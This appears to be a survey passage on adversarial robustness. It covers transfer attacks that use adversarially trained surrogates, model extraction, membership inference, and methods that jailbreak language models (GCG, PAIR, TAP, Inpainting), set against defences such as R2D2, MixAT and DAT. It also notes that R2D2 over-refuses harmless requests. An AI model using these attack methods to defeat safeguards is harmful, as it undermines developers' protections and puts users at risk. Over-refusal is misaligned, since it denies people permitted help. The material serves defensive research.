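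Adversarial training did much better on a similar measure in *RobustBlack*. On images that the networks initially classified correctly, it raised accuracy under MI-FGSM by 56 points, from 42.2% to 98.5%. The most likely reason is that adversarial training teaches the network to classify slightly altered images correctly, while many of the nine defences mainly interfere with the attack.

Djilani and colleagues also used a weaker attack than Mahmood and colleagues did, because they built their MI-FGSM images on an ordinary surrogate that had not been trained to copy the target. A direct comparison would require running Mahmood and colleagues' copying attack on an adversarially trained network, which neither study did.

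## When an adversarially trained model helps the attacker

Adversarial training can help attackers in ways that the success rate of attacks on the trained model doesn't measure. If a developer publishes the model, attackers can use it as a surrogate against other people's models, even if the published model is no easier to fool than before. Training can also harm the model's owner by making the model easier to copy through queries or by revealing which data it learned from. Adversarial training can also weaken a model directly, as it did on MNIST, where it made a network easier to fool with a few altered pixels.

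### Why adversarially trained surrogates can work better

A transfer attack works when the surrogate and the target rely on the same patterns in an image. Two ordinary networks may rely on different faint patterns. An adversarially trained surrogate largely ignores faint patterns, so the attacker has to alter broader patterns, which other networks are more likely to also use.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested ResNet-50 surrogates trained against ℓ2 changes of different sizes. They altered 1,000 ImageNet images by up to 16/255 per pixel so that the surrogate chose a particular wrong class, then sent them to other networks. The table gives the share of images that ordinary targets assigned to the chosen class:

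| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained at radius 0.1 | Surrogate trained at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A small amount of adversarial training made the surrogate more effective against every target. Against convolutional networks, attack success peaked at a radius of about 0.1 and then fell. Springer and colleagues suspect that a strongly trained surrogate doesn't use many of the faint patterns that ordinary targets depend on, so the attack doesn't alter them. Against adversarially trained targets, success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

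They also tested the shared-pattern explanation more directly. They altered one image until the surrogate's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to a second image, then measured how similar the target's internal responses to the two images were. With ViT as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.07 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.21 for one trained at radius 0.5, and 0.09 for one trained at radius 5.

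Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, found the same rise and fall and attributed it to two opposing effects. Training at a larger radius makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer, but also makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Most of the gain in smoothness comes at small radii, while gradient similarity keeps falling at larger ones. They suggest that similarity falls because the altered training images no longer look like samples from the natural data.

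Other research only partly supports the idea of shared patterns. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that, on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks with different architectures became insensitive to many of the same changes. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) found that networks' internal responses to ImageNet pictures became more alike as robustness increased. But on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, three of its four similarity measures showed no significant trend.

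The networks' predictions on unaltered images agreed less often as robustness increased, which Klabunde and colleagues traced to the final classification layer. But agreement rose with robustness on images altered to contain the patterns that one network uses. This second result is more relevant to transfer attacks, which also alter the patterns that one network uses. Robust networks seem to use many of the same patterns without making the same mistakes on unaltered images.

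### Hybrid attacks with better surrogates

Hybrid query-based attacks also use surrogates to decide what to send to the target. In BASES, the attacker uses the target's answers only to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. With ten surrogates, the attacker searches over ten numbers instead of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced BASES, reports success rates above 90% for targeted attacks with as few as three queries, but acknowledges that the attack needs a diverse set of surrogates. The attack can find only perturbations that fool some weighted mixture of the surrogates. If they are all ordinary networks, no set of weights may produce a perturbation that fools an adversarially trained target. TREMBA has a similar limitation because its generator learns from surrogates before the queries begin.

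Djilani and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker replaces ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones. For attacks that use a single surrogate, they compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2. For attacks that use several, they compared the earlier ordinary ensembles with robust surrogates that included a Swin-B. The perturbation limit was 4/255. These are some of the attack success rates:

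| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | TREMBA | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | GHOST | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | BASES | 1.26% | 12.55% |

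GHOST is a transfer attack that varies the connections inside the surrogate. Across all the attacks, adversarially trained surrogates lowered attack success on the ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35.19 percentage points but raised it on the adversarially trained targets by an average of 6.42 points.

LGV lost little on the ordinary target but was one of two attacks that failed to gain at least 2 points on the adversarially trained targets. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because LGV first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which may reduce the surrogate's robustness.

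Against Swin-L, BASES did much worse than Square Attack when it used ordinary surrogates, but better when it used adversarially trained ones. Square Attack succeeded on 8.65% of images using up to 1,000 queries. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised BASES's success rate from about a twentieth of AutoAttack's to almost half. An evaluator who ran hybrid attacks such as BASES only with ordinary surrogates would therefore badly underestimate these attacks.

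This case favoured the attacker because the Swin-B surrogate came from the same researchers as the Swin-L and had the same kind of defence. Few attackers will have a surrogate so similar to their target. But a similar architecture does not seem to be essential. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that those of adversarially trained targets aligned more closely with those of adversarially trained surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different.

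The attack on Swin-L improved because someone else had published a similar model, not because of Swin-L's own training. It still failed on more than 87% of images.

### *Defense That Attacks*

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied the same question with more models and much larger perturbations. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, both convolutional networks and transformers, against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. To save computation, they used each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. They compared these models with ordinary versions of the same architectures.

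Their main test used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 images by up to 16/255 with a gradient attack called MIG and sent no queries to the targets while building them. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
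|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Built on ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Built on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target, by about 6 points for ordinary targets and 35 points for adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues describe this as a risk to the ecosystem, because each new robust model gives attackers another good surrogate.

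The last row also shows that adversarial training can leave a model's owner worse off when attackers build their images on adversarially trained surrogates. Against these images, the adversarially trained targets were only half as accurate as the ordinary ones. Part of this gap comes from their lower accuracy on unaltered images, but they also kept a smaller share of that accuracy, 20% compared with 34% for the ordinary targets.

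However, the attack allowed changes eight times larger than those used in training. Even at 5/255, the eight adversarially trained targets were only 6% to 13% accurate under a white-box PGD attack, so they had almost no robustness left at 16/255. The result shows that an attacker can find these errors without access to the target, but not that adversarial training helps the attacker within the perturbation set it was meant to cover. In Djilani and colleagues' tests at 4/255, attacks using adversarially trained surrogates still succeeded less often against Swin-L than against the ordinary ResNet-50, with both GHOST and BASES.

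To explain the results, Awad and colleagues examined which parts of a picture most influence each network. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. A few pictures can only illustrate this explanation, but it fits the more systematic tests by Springer and colleagues.

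### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that adversarially trained surrogates work much better than ordinary ones against adversarially trained targets, but their results differ for ordinary targets. Djilani and colleagues found adversarially trained surrogates much worse against an ordinary ResNet-50, while Awad and colleagues found them somewhat better on average against eight ordinary networks.

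The most likely reason for the difference is how strongly each team's surrogates were adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues used a small radius of 2/255, while Djilani and colleagues chose some of the most robust models available and describe their work as complementary to research on mildly robust ones. Springer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that mild training makes a surrogate better for attacking ordinary targets, but that stronger training eventually makes it worse.

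Perturbation size probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 surrogate on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ordinary VGG-16 as the target. Adversarially training the surrogate raised the attack success rate from 11.2% to 14.7% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate did worse than the ordinary one against one target at 4/255 (65.3% compared with 70.7%) and equally well at 16/255.

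The architectures matter too. In Awad and colleagues' results, the ordinary version of a surrogate did better than the adversarially trained version in 5 of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Four of these were between closely related designs, such as EfficientNet-B0 and EfficientNet-B7. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore do best with an ordinary surrogate from the same family. Neither study varied training strength, perturbation size and architecture one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear.

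When the target is adversarially trained, a better attack algorithm does not make up for using an ordinary surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many gradient-based transfer attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Under a basic iterative attack, an ordinary VGG-16 misclassified 36.5% of images and an adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7%. GRA, one of the strongest attacks they tested, raised the VGG-16's error rate to 84.6% but the adversarially trained model's only to 49.7%. These rates count every misclassified image, so many of the adversarially trained model's errors probably had nothing to do with the attack.

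### Copying a model through queries

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can copy the target through queries, as Mahmood and colleagues' attacker did, and then attack the copy with gradients. This copying, called model extraction, also harms the owner directly, since a competitor can obtain an expensive model for the price of the queries.

Extracting a copy of the model takes many queries, but testing each new image made with the copy then takes only one. An attacker who uses 50,000 queries to build a copy could have used them to attack 50 images directly, at 1,000 queries each. Extraction is therefore most attractive to attackers who want to fool a model many times.

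*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. It compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the attacker queried a ResNet-34 with unrelated ImageNet pictures, shrunk to the network's input size, and trained a VGG-16 on the probabilities the ResNet-34 returned.

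The table gives the copies' accuracy on SVHN test images. The adversarially trained networks here used a radius of 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, and all three originals were about 96% accurate.

| Original network | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| Trained on FGSM images | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| Trained on PGD images | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |

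Copies of the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than copies of the ordinary networks at every budget, by up to 8 points with 15,000 queries and about 2 points with 50,000. They also agreed more often with the network they copied. Across the three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy and agreement, and say the attacker can need less than three quarters as many queries. On SVHN, though, the attacker could not halve the budget and get an equally accurate copy, because no copy made with 25,000 queries matched the 84.29% achieved with 50,000 against the ordinary network.

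The adversarial images in this experiment were generated in advance and added to the training set, and the network was then retrained. Standard adversarial training usually makes a network more robust than this method does and reduces its accuracy on unaltered images more, so it might not make the network easier to copy.

Copies of the adversarially trained networks also classified more adversarial images correctly than copies of the ordinary ones. This could make them better surrogates, because adversarially trained surrogates work well against similar targets. Khaled and colleagues showed that the adversarially trained networks were easier to copy, but they did not use the copies to attack the originals, so they did not show that the originals were easier to fool.

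Even a perfect copy gives the attacker only white-box access, so extraction is most dangerous when a model seems robust only because attackers can't see its gradients. If many-step training has removed most errors from the perturbation set, a copy mainly helps the attacker find the rest faster.

### Identifying the training data

Queries can also reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training set, which is called membership inference. This matters if, for example, everyone in that set was a patient at one hospital. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers by guessing that an image was in the training set if the model gave its correct label a high enough probability. On CIFAR-10, this guess was right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary network and 74.89%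 for a PGD-trained one, compared with 50% for random guessing. These are worst-case figures, because Song and colleagues used the threshold that worked best. The likely cause is that robustness generalises poorly to new images, so the network behaves more differently on training and test images. TRADES increased the risk less, to 61.18%, with almost the same accuracy on attacked test images as PGD training.

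## Language models trained against gradient-optimised prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. Adversarial training can teach a model to resist jailbreaks, but attacks on text differ from attacks on images. An attacker can change every pixel value in an image by up to 8, whereas a model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the attacker can only replace one token with another.

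An attacker also has more freedom against a language model than against an image classifier. An altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat, or the model's new answer isn't an error. A jailbreak can use any prompt that produces the harmful answer. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) therefore describes adversarial training against jailbreaks as restricting a model's possible outputs rather than making the model smoother. The perturbation set is close to all possible text, and a training attack can search only a tiny part of it.

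### Searching for tokens and rewriting prompts

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a white-box attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. The attacker picks the opening words of a compliant answer as the target string and searches for the suffix that makes those words most likely. The attacker uses gradients to find promising token replacements. Because replacing a token is a large, discrete change, the gradient only approximates its effect, and the attacker has to test many candidates on the model.

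*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attack that needs no gradients and automates the way people talk a model into complying. One language model writes a prompt in ordinary language, the target answers, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. The first model then uses the exchange to revise the prompt. PAIR usually runs 30 conversations of up to three rounds each, or 90 queries at most. It is a decision-based attack, although a written refusal gives the attacker more information than a bare label.

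TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), extends PAIR by writing several new versions of a prompt in each round and discarding the weaker ones. The extra versions raise the success rate, and discarding the weak ones saves queries.

On Vicuna-13B, an open model, Chao and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests, with an average of 10 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56% and used about 256,000 model evaluations per request. On Llama 2, each attack succeeded on less than 5% of requests. With images, a gradient attack is usually stronger than a query-based one and needs less computation, but neither advantage holds reliably for text.

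### How R2D2 trains against GCG

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) is the adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced alongside their benchmark. It uses GCG for the inner maximisation. One GCG prompt takes about 20 minutes to compute on a high-end chip, so building new ones for every batch would be far too slow. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts and keeps improving them as the model changes. Each of the 500 training steps has three parts:

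1. Pick eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG steps on each, against the current model.
3. Update the model's weights to resist the improved prompts.

Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

Two losses apply to the attacked prompts. If f(t | x) is the probability that the model gives to the target string t after prompt x, they are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

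The away loss penalises the model for assigning high probability to the target string. The loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and only 0.1 when it is 0.1. The toward loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to a fixed refusal. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

The inner maximisation is light. The run contains 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps. Counting resets, the pool holds about 500 different suffixes over the run, so each gets about 40 steps on average, compared with the 500 steps Chao and colleagues used for each attack.

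### What carried over to PAIR and TAP

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, an open model with no training to avoid harmful outputs. These are some of the attack success rates over all the text requests in their benchmark, HarmBench:

| Attack | How the attacker gets the prompt | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Optimises a suffix on the target | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, transferred | Optimises a suffix on four other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
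| Human jailbreaks | Uses fixed templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| Zero-shot | Has a model write prompts, with no feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Stochastic few-shot | Does the same, guided by the target's probabilities | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt after each answer | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Rewrites it in several ways and drops the weak ones | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, transferred | Rewrites prompts against GPT-4 instead | 69.3% | 54.3% |

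Every attack in the benchmark succeeded less often against R2D2, so training on GCG did not make the model easier to fool by rewriting prompts. But the protection carried over poorly to PAIR and TAP, whose successes fell by only 18% and 9%, compared with 92% for GCG. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broad robustness may require training on several kinds of attack.

The target's feedback explains part of this pattern. Zero-shot and stochastic few-shot prompts worked about equally well on Zephyr, but on R2D2 the stochastic few-shot prompts, which are guided by the target's probabilities, succeeded six times as often. But a well-disguised request can get past R2D2 without any search on R2D2 itself. Prompts that TAP had refined against GPT-4 still succeeded on 54.3% of requests.

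The comparison with Zephyr probably overstates the benefit of R2D2's adversarial training. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B, not from Zephyr, which derives from the same base. Ordinary refusal training, without any attacks, might have produced some of the gains. Against Mistral 7B Instruct, which also derives from that base, PAIR succeeded on 52.5% of requests and TAP on 62.5%, so R2D2's advantage shrinks to 4.5 percentage points against PAIR and 1.7 against TAP.

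Llama 2 7B Chat shows that robustness to GCG is a poor predictor of robustness to attacks that rewrite prompts, such as PAIR and TAP. Its developers had people look for jailbreaks over several rounds and trained the model on what they found. GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against this model, far more than against R2D2, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 9.3%.

### Robustness to suffixes or gradient masking

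GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2. Either few suffixes make the target string likely, or such suffixes exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. The second case would be gradient masking.

Transferred suffixes help to separate the two explanations because they don't depend on R2D2's gradients. None of them succeeded on R2D2, so they did worse than the suffixes GCG optimised on R2D2 directly. In the one-step-trained Inception-v3, by contrast, transferred images revealed masking by doing better than attacks that used the model's own gradients. *MixAT* (2025) also found that suffixes built on three Zephyr-based models never worked on R2D2, while suffixes built on R2D2 itself succeeded on 2.5% of requests.

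This suggests real robustness to suffixes but isn't conclusive. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable, so a failed GCG run is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD run on an image. GCG also optimises for one particular opening to the model's response, and the model can comply without using that opening.

The prompts that PAIR and TAP produce lie outside the set of suffixes searched during R2D2's training, which is enough to explain why these attacks still work, even without masking. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) supports this explanation. It found that R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure but usually complied when requests used another.

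According to measurements in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), GCG suffixes can leave a model's internal refusal signals strongly active, whereas PAIR's rewrites often activate them only partly. Training on GCG prompts may therefore mostly teach a model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, and teach it less about recognising disguised ones.

R2D2 also often refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests in its training data. When *MixAT* repeated their test with 40 harmless requests phrased like those in HarmBench, R2D2 answered 30% of them and Zephyr answered all of them. Some of R2D2's low attack success rates may therefore come from refusing any request phrased like the harmful ones in its training data.

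A second set of tests in *MixAT* fits this account. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on only 7.5% of 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, but on 87.5% of 40 from XSTest, close to its 90% success rate against Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues measured a much higher success rate against R2D2 on HarmBench requests, 48.0%. The two studies used different subsets and may have set up PAIR differently, so exactly how vulnerable R2D2 is to rewriting is uncertain.

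### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

Xhonneux and colleagues use continuous adversarial training (CAT) to avoid the slow search over tokens. A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which an attacker with access to the weights can change slightly. The training attack is much like PGD on an image, except that each step is chosen to make a particular harmful answer more likely. The change to each embedding must stay inside a small ball. CAT takes ten such steps per prompt, and the whole training run needs about 299 times less computation than R2D2.

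Most of these altered embeddings don't correspond to real tokens, so nobody could type them. A rewritten prompt, however, usually has different tokens in a different order and falls well outside the ball. The containment argument therefore doesn't apply to PAIR, and any protection has to come from the model generalising. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that models from five families did generalise after their training, becoming substantially more robust to GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.

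Latent adversarial training (LAT) is similar but changes the activations in the model's hidden layers. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that one such method moved jailbreak prompts further from harmless requests in the hidden layers of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. This could help against rewritten prompts as well as suffixes, because it acts on how the model represents a request rather than on particular tokens.

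### Combining rewrites with gradients

MixAT adds rewriting to the training attack. It first has another model rephrase about half of the harmful requests, using a range of persuasion strategies, and then applies CAT's gradient attack to the embeddings of the result. If R(x) is the set of rephrasings of a request x, the perturbation set is:

$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

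The training attack can therefore search a small ball around each rephrasing, where CAT searches only around the original wording. The table gives attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests:

| Training | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, PAIR | Llama 3 8B, TAP | Qwen2.5 32B, GCG | Qwen2.5 32B, PAIR | Qwen2.5 32B, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 47.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
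| Gradients only (CAT) | 7.5% | 70.0% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| Rewrites only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| Both (MixAT) | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

On Llama 3, CAT sharply reduced GCG's success but did nothing against PAIR or TAP. On Qwen it helped against all three. By contrast, training on rewrites alone gave no protection against GCG on either model.

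The Qwen results are the best evidence here that gradient-based training can help against query-based attacks. Neither CAT nor rewrites alone stopped PAIR on most requests, but the combination stopped it on 39 of the 40. The training used neither PAIR nor TAP, although its persuasive rewrites resemble the prompts these attacks produce.

More frequent refusal does not explain MixAT's advantage over CAT. XSTest also contains 250 harmless requests that might look suspicious. On Llama 3, the MixAT model answered 40% of them and the CAT model 48%; on Qwen, they answered 47% and 42%. Both methods made the models refuse more than half of these requests, whereas the original models answered at least 98%. The models trained only on rewrites answered 84% and 92%, so weaker training may partly explain their poor results.

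These tests are also noisy, because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate and the attacks involve chance. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. Results for very robust models varied much less. Three PAIR runs against a MixAT-trained Zephyr succeeded on between 0% and 2.5% of requests. MixAT's large advantage is therefore more reliable than the small differences between other methods.

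### Phrasings missing from the training data

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested these methods with two further attacks. Best-of-N sends many random variations of a prompt until one works. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. Attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests were:

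| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% |
| MixAT with added GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT stopped Best-of-N completely and more than halved PAIR's success rate, whereas in the *MixAT* tests it had not helped against PAIR on the same base model. Hu and colleagues used a modified version of CAT, different requests and a different judge, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Inpainting, however, still succeeded against every earlier defence on at least 77% of requests.

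Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss around a fixed list of prompts, but people can phrase the same request in many other ways, such as in the past tense or in another language. The model may resist every small change to its training prompts and still fail on a new phrasing. GCG can miss this weakness because it only adds a suffix to the request without rewording it.

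Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the diffusion model to write 1,000 new prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective and applies CAT to them. They also prove a bound on how far the risk under the generated prompts can be from the risk under real ones:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

M is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the generated prompts differ from the ones people would write for the same answers. If M is 1 and ε is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2. The bound gives a reason to expect better prompts to help, but it cannot be used to certify a model because nobody can measure ε.

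The experiments support the explanation. Increasing the number of training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on more effective prompts also helped. At equal levels of compliance with harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of attacks, compared with 39% for a model trained on the 16 least effective.

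DAT's large gain against Inpainting should be treated with some caution, because the training prompts came from the same technique as the test attack. Against PAIR, which it had not trained on, DAT did better than CAT but worse than MixAT on Llama 3. On Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR succeeded on 0% of requests against DAT and 2% against MixAT.

The generated prompts and the gradient attack both contributed to DAT's robustness. A version trained on the generated prompts without the gradient attack did slightly better against Inpainting, which succeeded on 23% of requests, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88%.

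### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A developer can collect attack prompts once and train the model to resist them, but then the model only has to handle a fixed list. The developer can instead run new searches against the model throughout training, so that the attack keeps changing as the model learns, as in PGD training on images.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including three that train models on attacks the researchers consider fixed or weak. One of these, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content towards a refusal. The other two, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, defend against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model processes for a user.

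The researchers used two main automated attacks on these defences. In one, a language model generates prompts and is trained by reinforcement learning on their scores. In the other, a genetic algorithm keeps the best prompts so far and a language model modifies them. Neither attack needs the target's gradients.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark with a fixed set of attack prompts. The genetic search raised the rate to 96%.

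The rise from 2% to 96% compares two attacks on the same model, so it shows how misleading the fixed prompts were. To measure how much the training helped, an evaluator would need to run the same search on the model without the defence. Circuit Breakers did help against a weaker attacker. Hu and colleagues found that it reduced PAIR's success rate from 30% to 9%. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources and did not try to measure how much harder each defence made the attack.

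Adversarial training seems to give meaningful robustness only when the developer optimises attacks against the model as it trains, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that optimisation. An experiment in *MixAT* supports the first condition. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original model raised the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3.

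R2D2 optimised its attacks during training but searched only suffixes, and rewritten prompts still succeeded against the trained model. CAT, MixAT and DAT also run a gradient attack during training, and MixAT and DAT start it from a wider range of phrasings. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, but none of these four methods, so it is unknown how well these methods resist an attacker who adapts over many more queries than PAIR uses.

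## Defences aimed at the query process

Adversarial training is meant to remove errors from the perturbation set. A developer can instead leave the errors in place and make them harder to find by changing how the model answers queries. Most of these defences protect image classifiers against score-based attacks. They need little or no extra training and usually reduce accuracy much less than adversarial training does, but most do nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores.

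### Random noise

The simplest defence adds fresh random noise to every input before classifying it. Qin, Fan and colleagues, in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), analysed an attacker who compares the scores at x and x + μu, where u is a random direction and μ the step size. The defender adds noise of size ν to both inputs. If the margin is roughly linear nearby, with gradient g, the difference that the attacker measures is:

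$$\mu\, g^{T}u \;+\; \nu\, g^{T}(v_1-v_2)$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is noise from the defender's two random draws, v₁ and v₂. The noise is typically √2·ν/μ times as large as the signal. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, this ratio is about 28, so a single comparison gives almost no information about the gradient. With both set to 0.01, the ratio is only 1.4, and NES still succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

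Attackers can respond by taking longer steps, but these make the gradient estimate less accurate. They can also send the same input M times and average the answers, which reduces the noise by a factor of √M but uses M times as many queries. With a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate on a noise-defended CIFAR-10 network from 69.9% to 87.9%. On ImageNet it lowered the success rate of NES from 23.8% to 21.9%, because NES ran out of queries.

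Qin, Fan and colleagues also combined noise with adversarial training. The table gives attack success rates at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, after they had tuned each attack's step size and averaging:

| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 96.60% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 93.60% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 89.48% | 19% | 38% | 50% |
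| CIFAR-10, both | 87.40% | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| ImageNet, none | 74.90% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet, noise | 73.00% | 76% | 46% | 90% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 61.60% | 28% | 58% | 84% |
| ImageNet, both | 58.15% | 14% | 19% | 61% |

Noise alone barely hindered Square Attack, probably because changing a whole square shifts the score by more than the noise does. Combining noise with adversarial training worked better than either defence alone against all three attacks. This is partly because adversarially trained networks tolerate more noise, which allowed ν = 0.05 instead of 0.02.

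Developers can also add noise to a network's hidden features or to its output scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compared both methods with input noise on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Square Attack succeeded on 79% of images with input noise, 71% with feature noise and 66% with output noise. The noise lowered accuracy by 3.4, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively.

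Their own defence multiplies all the logits by one random positive number, which never changes the predicted label. It reduced Square Attack's success rate to 43% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet, and remained fairly effective when they averaged repeated answers. But an attacker who sees all the logits can do better than averaging. Dividing each logit by the gap between the highest and the lowest cancels the random number with a single query.

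### Scores that point the wrong way

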